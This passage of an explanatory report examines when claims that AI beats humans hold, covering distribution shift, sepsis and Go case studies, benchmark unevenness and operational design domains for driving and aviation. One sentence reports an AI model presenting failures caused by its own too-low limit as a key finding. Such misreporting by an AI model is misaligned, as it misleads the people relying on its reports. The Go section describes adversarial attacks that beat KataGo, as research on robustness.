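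D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On the ordinary test, all 50 copies scored about 76%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of around a tenth of a point. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation grew to more than two points. They found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Copies that scored alike on the usual test scored differently on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

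For the crossing 50 metres ahead, this means evidence about one trained detector doesn't automatically apply to the next version. A supplier might retrain the detector on the same images and get the same test score, but deliver a detector that behaves differently in fog.

Engineers can't yet calculate these differences in advance from theory. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers can predict some behaviour of neural networks, such as the gains from more computing power, but these predictions typically apply "only within closely related settings". The law of gravity, by contrast, applies to both a falling stone and the Moon. Nguyen adds that conclusions about which method works best often change when researchers widen an experiment. A ranking of people against models could change in the same way.

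### ImageNet, collected twice

The best-known comparison of people and machines under a mild shift concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2015 He, Zhang, Ren and Sun reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their network had surpassed human performance. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 4.94% of the images, compared with 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from one researcher, who had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 images. A second person, who labelled 258, had an error rate of 12%.

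*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on a new test set, built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed, so the older test had still been useful for choosing between them. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that part of the drop came from noise in the selection process, which had made the new images harder than intended. After a correction for this, only about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

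If the models did worse on the new images because those images are harder for everyone, people should do worse on them too. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people on the categories and tested them on both sets. They also had many of the images relabelled, so that a photograph of a computer on a desk could count as either. Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but the five people were as accurate on them as on the old ones.

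Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people overall. On the 590 categories of objects, people led the best model by 4 points on the original images and by 10 on the new ones. The models presumably made up the difference on living things, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Someone who needs to identify dog breeds and someone who needs to identify objects could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

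### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents listed the model's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, which they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

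At the alarm setting examined in the study, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight alarms was correct. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183, or 7%, to whom staff had not given antibiotics in time. This measures what the model would have added to the doctors' work, though the study did not compare the two directly.

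Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may reflect a different definition of sepsis rather than different patients. The model also seems to have drawn much of its apparent skill from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the Michigan records in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection.

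By then Epic had changed the product. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, STAT, 2022) reported that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should reduce the shift between hospitals, but each hospital then has to check its own model.

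### Losing at Go to weak players

In the examples so far, nobody chose the new conditions to make the model fail, but an opponent in the board game Go can do so. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat their program.

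An attacker can beat the Go program KataGo by building a small, safe group of stones and letting KataGo surround it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures it. A person can learn the method. Pelrine, a strong amateur who took part in the research, used it in early 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

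KataGo was strong against the opponents it had met, but these were mostly copies of itself, and none had reason to play the way the attacker did. The attacker found a condition whose weight in the sum was close to zero during training and gave it all the weight. Even a high average performance against normal opponents does not protect against such an attack.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against an attack that uses a ring of stones to beat Go programs. The first was adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, which its developers had already done. The second was training attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, and the third was building a Go program on a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs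 in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Weaknesses in a Go program should be relatively easy to repair, because the rules are fixed, the board is small and the program can play unlimited practice games. A pedestrian detector faces fewer deliberate attackers, and ordinary traffic should expose its weak points less efficiently than a trained attacker would. But a detector used for billions of miles will still encounter many odd scenes by chance.

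### General-purpose models

The problem takes a different form with large language models, because developers don't design them for a single task. A single index often summarizes their ability, but it is again an average over a chosen mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains one such index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. The order reverses when only software engineering is counted, with Fable at 167 and Astra at 164.

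Epoch has also tested models on its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

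In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the index, but in Epoch's exercise Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, a gap that an employer relying on the index would not have expected.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on a different set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering. Epoch's collection is small, so a few different tasks could have narrowed or widened the 17-point gap. The two results don't contradict each other, because neither group measured an advantage that holds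 for all work.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Much of the unevenness in model performance is between tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks that need a person's judgement. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can confirm that a proof is valid or that code runs. It is harder to apply to choosing a research topic, where success is hard to define and may take years to show. When a model moves from checkable to open-ended work, it therefore leaves the conditions in which it had most of its practice.

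METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour.

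Models did less well on METR's open-ended tests. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet the minimum standard without METR wanting to use it, and the higher rating shows that models are improving at open-ended work too.

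*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If performance on both is improving, the gap can grow only if verifiable tasks are improving faster. METR's evidence is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because there is no agreed scale for comparing hours of programming with the quality of a philosophical judgement. Newsroom America reports that Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

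OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, time horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios need to be read with caution because they compare company data with an extrapolation from an index, not with METR's direct measurements, and because the companies' tasks are messier by nature. Even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, a manager who planned work from the index would badly overestimate the length of tasks the models could handle.

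### What broader training has fixed

One could argue that narrow training data caused most of the older failures. The pneumonia networks learned from two sources and the ImageNet classifiers from one collection. A model trained on every kind of weather, camera and patient would encounter fewer conditions that its training data didn't cover.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, gave early support to this view. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a conventional classifier in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On the re-collected images, the classifier scored 64.3% and CLIP scored 70.1%. On sketches of the same objects, the classifier scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%. With its broader training, CLIP lost about half as much accuracy as the classifier on the re-collected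 images and less than a third as much on the sketches.

General-purpose models have kept closing gaps since. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, from architecture to video, and measures the share of results that human judges rate at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from its own collection because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say the group now partly automates that step.

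The kinds of failure have also changed. Nguyen's examples of uneven ability include a model that solves research-level mathematics yet asserts that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models' weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, but that the models still do much worse than people in important parts of many tasks. This is progress, but the remaining weaknesses are harder for a user to notice than a wrong comparison of two decimals. An expert may need an hour to reject a plausible research plan that depends on a poor choice.

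Evidence about why broad training helps also limits what the reply can show. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted a huge collection of web images by style and trained CLIP models only on the photographs. Much of the advantage on drawings disappeared. CLIP had done well on sketches largely because its training data included sketches, so the sketch test partly measured performance under conditions it had already seen.

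Broad training data therefore help mainly with the conditions they contain. This is still useful to a buyer, since a model that has learned from fog is more useful than one that has not. But when the data are billions of images from the web, even the developer may not know whether they include people with umbrellas on a British crossing, seen from 50 metres away.

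## Writing down the operating conditions

A developer who can't list everything in the training data can still write down where, when and with what equipment the model is supposed to work. Engineers who build self-driving cars call this list the operational design domain (ODD). In a claim that a model outperforms humans under conditions C, the ODD specifies C. Testers need it to choose test cases, and buyers need it to see whether the claim applies to them.

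Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, trace the term "operational design domain" (ODD) to J3016, the engineering association SAE's standard for levels of driving automation. J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as places, weather, times of day and types of road. Under ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for writing ODDs, only a car that can drive itself everywhere has no limits to list.

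### Scenery, environment and moving objects

ISO's scheme comes from PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which Khastgir (2020) wrote for BSI, the British standards body. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025. Its successor, *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. ISO published that standard in August 2023, and it is still current.

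Both standards sort conditions into three categories. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, tunnels, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, fog, dust and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

Khastgir gives units for many entries. Developers should state rain in millimetres per hour and give the period and area of the measurement, because a shower can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. "Illuminance above 2,000 lux, averaged over ten seconds" is a usable entry because an instrument can show whether the condition holds, whereas two engineers can look at the same street and disagree about whether it has "good light".

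Everyday words for operating conditions can mean very different things in different documents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists conditions for a self-parking car, and its "sunlight" category starts at about 108 lux. That category includes a scene at 500 lux, which Khastgir's list classes as low ambient light. Numerical limits can also be written incorrectly. One of Khastgir's worked examples permits bends with a radius of curvature below "1/500 m", which literally means a radius under 2 millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a radius of at least 500 metres.

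A vague entry also commits the developer to more than a precise one does. Khastgir requires a developer who lists a broad heading to comply with everything beneath it, so a developer who lists only "rainfall" has promised that the system will perform in a cloudburst of more than 100 mm an hour.

### Designed for, tested and met in use

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system is designed for. People often confuse these with the conditions it has been tested in or the conditions it meets in use. Suppose a carmaker designs its detector to work at pelican crossings but tests it on JAAD, a collection of driving videos that contains no pelican crossings. Pelican crossings are then in the ODD but untested. Fog will occur at these crossings whether or not the carmaker designed the detector for it. The test supports relying on the detector only in conditions that are both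 in the ODD and tested, and the car needs a fallback for conditions outside the ODD.

ISO has two terms for the conditions a car operates in. The target operational domain is the set of conditions the car is likely to meet where its operator plans to run it, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. ISO's text is inconsistent about how the target domain relates to the operational design domain (ODD). It describes the target domain as often the larger of the two, and a few lines later it describes the ODD as generally the larger. The target domain is larger for most real cars, but it makes sense to require that the ODD be larger.

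Training data can also fall outside the written conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained it on images from LARD, a public dataset made for this task. Only 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 training images (64%) were views from an aircraft position and angle that the written conditions allow. Cappi and colleagues had earlier reported that LARD's training images span the whole permitted range of positions. Both findings can be true, because a dataset can cover the whole range and also include images outside it. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the written conditions before training.

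### The detector's conditions, step by step

For the detector at the British crossing, a carmaker could first list the attributes under ISO's headings, then give each one a measurable range and identify the sensor or record that would reveal a breach. In the table below, the daylight condition and the top speed of 60 km/h come from Gauerhof and colleagues. The other limits are illustrative, and a carmaker would have to defend each one with test results.

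| Attribute | Permitted range | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Zebra and pelican crossings in Great Britain that are on the approved map | Satellite position and map version |
| Speed of the car | Up to 60 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors |
| Illuminance | Above 2,000 lux, averaged over 10 seconds | Light sensor behind the windscreen |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Rain sensor calibrated against a gauge |
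| Visibility | At least 500 metres | Roadside visibility meter or weather-service report |
| Pedestrians | Any age, height or posture, with or without a wheelchair, pram or umbrella | Recorded video, checked afterwards |
| Camera | Stated model and mounting height, with less than 1% of the lens obscured | Camera self-test and service log |

The camera fits under none of the three headings. ISO deals with the state of the vehicle itself in an annex.

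The last column can expose a weak entry. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a driving simulator, whose written conditions allow at most one pedestrian. Engineers control the number of pedestrians in a simulator, but a car on a real road would have to rely on its detector to notice a second one, and the detector might be the part that had failed.

Excluding people is also different from excluding bad weather or darkness, because a car can avoid driving in those conditions but can't keep toddlers off a crossing. SMIRK's engineers did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road, so a carmaker that copied this limit would have no evidence about how its system responds to someone who has fallen over. The entry for pedestrians therefore has to cover everyone the car could encounter where it operates, even though this makes the performance requirement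 harder to meet.

The next items to write down are forbidden combinations, which are values that are acceptable separately but not together. Khastgir gives the example of a car that may travel at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. The crossing needs a similar rule because of braking distance. At the braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assume, a car stops from 60 km/h in about 25 metres. If standing water halved that rate, the car would need all 50 metres to stop, leaving no room for reaction time, whereas at 40 km/h it would stop in about 22 metres. The carmaker might therefore forbid speeds above 40 km/h when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h.

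Low sun also needs a rule, because the illuminance entry doesn't cover glare. A scene can be far brighter than 2,000 lux while the sun dazzles the camera. The carmaker could forbid driving with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the camera's line of sight. The car can calculate both angles from its clock, position and heading. Khastgir notes that a plain checklist may fail to capture such dependencies, so they need their own written rules.

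The last step attaches the performance requirement. SMIRK's engineers adapted theirs from Gauerhof and colleagues:

- Within 50 metres, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians.
- Within 80 metres, it must place each person to within 50 centimetres.
- Within 80 metres, it may raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a person within 80 metres in no more than one of the five.

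A detector can meet the first of these limits and fail the last. If each image carried an independent 7% chance of a miss, which only just meets the first limit, about 96% of five-image sequences would contain one miss or none, too few to meet the last limit. The false-alarm limit applies only when SMIRK's radar has found an object less than four seconds from a collision. A detector that ran continuously on 30 images a second could meet the same limit and still raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds.

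To claim that the detector outperforms humans, the carmaker would add that it misses fewer people than licensed drivers do when they watch the same clips. The carmaker should make this claim for each condition, not only for the average.

### From weather and distance to pixels

A detector receives pixels, not lux readings or millimetres of rain, so engineers have to work out what each condition does to the image. Size is the easiest case. In a simple camera model, an object of height *H* at distance *D* appears

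*h* = *f* × *H* / *D*

pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 45-degree field of view, *f* is about 2,318. An adult 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres is then 79 pixels tall, and a toddler of 80 centimetres is 37 pixels tall. Gauerhof and colleagues computed their miss rates for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, so those rates give no evidence about the toddler. SMIRK's camera is only 752 pixels wide, and with it even the adult shrinks to about 30 pixels.

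Cappi and colleagues made this translation for the landing aircraft. At the level of the whole system, they set ranges for six quantities. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path of between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and it may roll by no more than 10 degrees either way. The ranges and geometry then determine where the runway can appear in the image and what shapes it can have there.

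Weather has no such formula. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as ranges of image contrast and brightness, and they want engineers to justify each translation. Different causes can produce the same image. For example, mist and a dirty lens both lower contrast. A limit on contrast would cover both, but a mechanic couldn't use it to work out which one was the cause.

Cappi and colleagues also sorted the features that people use to recognise a runway by importance. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A nearby control tower may support the decision, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. If a model relies on the vegetation, they want developers to remove the bias by changing the training data or retraining. Developers can use this sorting to look for shortcuts before the aircraft flies somewhere with different vegetation.

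Conditions set for the whole system can be met even when the image is nearly useless. Dario and colleagues corrupted 2,212 test images in several ways but left the recorded position and angle of the aircraft unchanged, so limits on position and angle could not have distinguished the corrupted images from the originals. The model's error rate was 20% on the original images. At the strongest settings, it rose to 29% with simulated fog, 62% with out-of-focus blur and 82% with random noise.

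Those limits did little to identify difficult images in the original set either. The published results imply that about a fifth of the images were outside the permitted positions and angles, and that the model made errors on 22% of those and 20% of the rest. The limits may still be right for pilots and regulators, who need to know where the aircraft may use the system.

### Conditions derived from data

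Experts usually write an ODD early in a project, before anyone knows how the model behaves. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from collected data instead. They treat each recorded set of conditions, such as a speed together with a rain rate, as a point. Around each point *i* they place a function αᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions *x*, they combine the functions of all *N* points:

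α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

If two recorded points each give a value of 0.5 and the rest give almost nothing, the result is 0.75. The new conditions count as inside the ODD if the result reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold using records they had held back, and they limit how often it may wrongly exclude permitted conditions. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, they shrink the functions around the points responsible until its score is low enough.

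The method can capture dependencies that experts would struggle to write down. Suppose a car's records show fast driving in dry weather and slow driving in heavy rain. An outline with straight edges drawn around all the points would also include fairly fast driving in moderate rain, which nobody recorded. A boundary built from individual points can leave that region out.

Experts still have to decide which records count as inside the ODD and which quantities to record. If nobody records umbrellas, the method can't draw a boundary around them. A condition recorded once shapes the ODD as much as the same condition recorded a thousand times, although Christensen and colleagues keep the counts as separate evidence of coverage. Records show where a system has operated, but don't by themselves show that it operated safely there.

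Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine the two approaches for their parking system. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. Then they refine the limits on those conditions by using data from simulated drives to train a decision tree, an algorithm that learns yes-or-no rules. The example rules they print contradict each other. Two of them set the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, but one puts any car travelling faster than 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts a car inside if it exceeds 56.64 km/h and rain is below a stated limit. A car travelling at 60 km/h with rain below that limit would therefore be both inside and outside the ODD. An expert would probably notice this quickly, so it is worth having one read the output.

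### Conditions that a computer can read

Software can catch some errors too, if the conditions are in a form it can process. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote a template for the ISO scheme in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Each attribute has a type and, where it makes sense, a range. In their example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default value, so a developer has to choose left or right before the software will accept the file. The software can then convert the conditions into other formats for testing tools or draw them as a diagram for reviewers.

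These checks show that an entry follows the template, but the template may be wrong for the road. One of Khastgir's examples requires lanes at least 3.7 metres wide, and Skoglund and colleagues' sample template would reject that requirement. Default values carry a similar risk, because a developer can accept one without thinking about it.

Skoglund and colleagues also had to decide whether the ODD includes conditions that nobody mentions. They chose a restrictive definition, under which it includes only what the developer has specified. A permissive definition would include everything the developer hasn't excluded. The restrictive definition is safer for a pedestrian detector, because if the developer forgets to consider fog, the claim doesn't cover fog. Under a permissive definition, the same oversight would commit the carmaker to claiming that the detector works in fog, even though it had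 never tested this.

### Intended use in medicine, EU law and aviation

Medical regulators have long required something similar. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. In the United States, a device's indications for use describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its indications are limited to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400.

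Hawkins and colleagues likewise want developers of a cancer-screening model to define which types and configurations of X-ray machine may supply its images.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses the term "intended purpose", which it defines as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The instructions for a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Sales material counts towards the intended purpose under both this law and the medical one, so a manufacturer that advertises its program as better than radiologists, without saying at what, may be widening the purpose it has to justify.

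An intended purpose is usually less exact than an operational design domain (ODD). It identifies the task, the users and the patients, but neither EU definition requires a measurable limit for each condition. A hospital may need to add its own limits, such as the software version of its scanner or the lowest image resolution it will accept.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the ODD almost unchanged. J3016 applies the term to a driving system or feature, while EASA's 2024 concept paper applies it to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the aircraft's systems that contains the model. Cappi and colleagues link this difference to the need to set requirements for the model's data, so they wrote conditions for both the landing and the image. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

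### Too hard to specify, or too narrow to use

Dario and colleagues point out that developers mostly use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain. If engineers could describe in measurable terms every way a pedestrian can look, they could program the detector by hand. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a model to do and the explicit requirements they manage to write. They add that developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data, and that leaving them vague is part of machine learning's appeal.

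The detector's conditions avoid part of this problem because they don't define a pedestrian. They limit place, light, speed and equipment, which engineers can measure, and leave appearance to the training data. But the entry for pedestrians still has the problem, because it permits any age, height or posture without giving a range that a tester could work through. For example, someone in a carnival costume is within every limit in the table but may not resemble anything in the training data.

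ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur where a car operates, and it calls for fallback manoeuvres when the car leaves its ODD. A fallback can't help with the costume, because the car is still inside its ODD. The objection therefore rules out a complete specification, but a partial one is still worth having, since a carmaker that has written "above 2,000 lux" can't later present its daytime results as evidence about night.

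The opposite danger is a set of conditions so narrow that the claim is true but useless. LARD shows how this can happen without any attempt to mislead. An object detector can't easily tell which of several parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so Cappi and colleagues limited the ODD to positions on the approach to only one. Their image generator couldn't simulate bad weather, so they added clear daylight as a condition. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) note that the first version of the dataset covered only single-runway airports, while airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

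SMIRK's written conditions are narrower still, covering only a rural road with no other traffic and the sun overhead. Its engineers chose them so that they could complete a full safety case for a demonstration, and they warn against using the system in a real vehicle. Such narrow conditions are reasonable for studying a method, but a system limited to them would be no use to somebody buying a car.

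Conditions that each cover most journeys can together exclude many of them. If each of the seven conditions in the detector's table held on 90% of journeys, independently of the others, all seven would hold on only 48%. The excluded journeys may also be the ones that matter most. Most pedestrian deaths on American roads happen in the dark, so a minimum of 2,000 lux would exclude most of the deaths that a detector might prevent. A carmaker could show this by publishing, alongside its claim, the share of journeys and of serious accidents that its conditions cover.

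Developers can widen the conditions as their evidence grows. Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery, most of which have several runways. They also label runways just outside the permitted limits so that researchers can study what happens near the boundary. They still require clear weather. Operators sometimes have to narrow the conditions after launch, as robotaxi companies have done in recalls.

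### General-purpose AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending ODDs to AI in general, including large language models. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general model without knowing what it is for, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design, and they have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and organises the conditions under five headings:

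- the field of application, such as law or health
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the parts of the system through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as data and money

The case for assessing each use separately is strong, and current models' uneven results across kinds of work support it. But the headings are closer to a checklist of hazards than to operating conditions. No sensor can detect the boundary between law and journalism. A user's religion isn't a range within which a system works either, though an assessor can use it to decide where to look for unfair treatment.

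Operating conditions are harder to write down when users choose their own tasks. A carmaker decides that its detector will look for pedestrians, so only the surroundings vary, but a chatbot's task can change from one message to the next. Somebody who wants help with a letter to a landlord may go on to ask whether to withhold the rent, and then whether mould in the flat could be causing a child's cough. The developer can forbid some uses in its terms of service, but this is a permissive definition, which allows everything it doesn't exclude, and nobody has compared the model with people on most of the uses it allows.

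Conditions are easier to write once an organisation builds a general model into a product with one purpose. A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters can specify the wards, the language, the longest patient record the model may process, its exact version and the doctors who must approve each draft. The hospital's computers can log all of these. Under the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Whoever writes the conditions must find out how the model performs within them, since the developer's benchmark scores come from other tasks. The hospital must also either stop staff from asking the tool about drug doses or include that use in the conditions and test it.

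## Testing across the stated conditions

Once the conditions are in writing, testers can work out which examples they need. If a pedestrian detector is supposed to work in rain of up to 7.6 mm an hour, they must test it on images taken in rain of about that strength. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to turn the conditions into requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. These requirements apply to the training data, the developers' own test data and the verification data.

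### Four requirements on the data

Data are relevant if they match the setting where the model will work. Footage for testing a car's detector should be filmed from where the camera will sit on the car, not from the air. For a model that reads X-rays in British hospitals, the images should come from the types of machine those hospitals use, because other machines may process images differently. Developers can use data from a slightly different source, such as an experimental version of the car, but they have to record why the difference shouldn't matter.

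Complete data cover the whole range of each condition. For a car that drives at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues suggest collecting images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on rural roads, and under street lamps. Combinations of conditions are harder to cover because their number grows quickly.

Accurate data have correct labels, so someone must first decide what counts as correct. The crossing detector has to place each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, but an arm held out towards the road reaches about 80 centimetres from the middle of the body, so two careful labellers could disagree by more than the permitted error. Hawkins and colleagues suggest always recording the part of the person closest to the roadway.

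Medical labels are harder to settle because experts disagree about what an image shows. Hawkins and colleagues credit the figure mentioned earlier, a 30% fall in measured errors after a change of labels, to *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). In that study, three retina specialists separately graded photographs for diabetic eye disease, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of the 210 images that the consensus graded as moderate disease or worse. Marks from dust or the lens, which can look like tiny swellings in a blood vessel, were a common source of disagreement.

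Krause and colleagues then scored three models against both sets of labels. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC) for ranking images with moderate or worse disease above the rest.

| Model | Majority vote | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

On this measure, the better labels did not reduce any of the error rates. The second model ranked 2.2% of pairs wrongly when judged against the majority vote and 4.0% when judged against the consensus. The 30% fall presumably refers to another measure or another grade of disease. The labels alone changed the result a great deal, so a buyer comparing two models tested on differently labelled images could easily pick the worse one.

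Labels affect the human baseline too. If the majority vote counts as the right answer, a specialist who is the only one to spot real damage is marked wrong. If the consensus reached through discussion counts, the specialists who took part have an advantage because they helped decide the answers. Krause and colleagues therefore also tested three ophthalmologists who had no part in the discussion.

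Balance concerns how many examples of each kind a dataset contains. A dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can still include hardly any women. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with the kidney-injury model mentioned earlier, which Google's AI company DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) presented in 2019. Its patients were 93.6% male. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* quotes the two organizations' own warning that the model did worse for women, who made up 6.38% of the patients.

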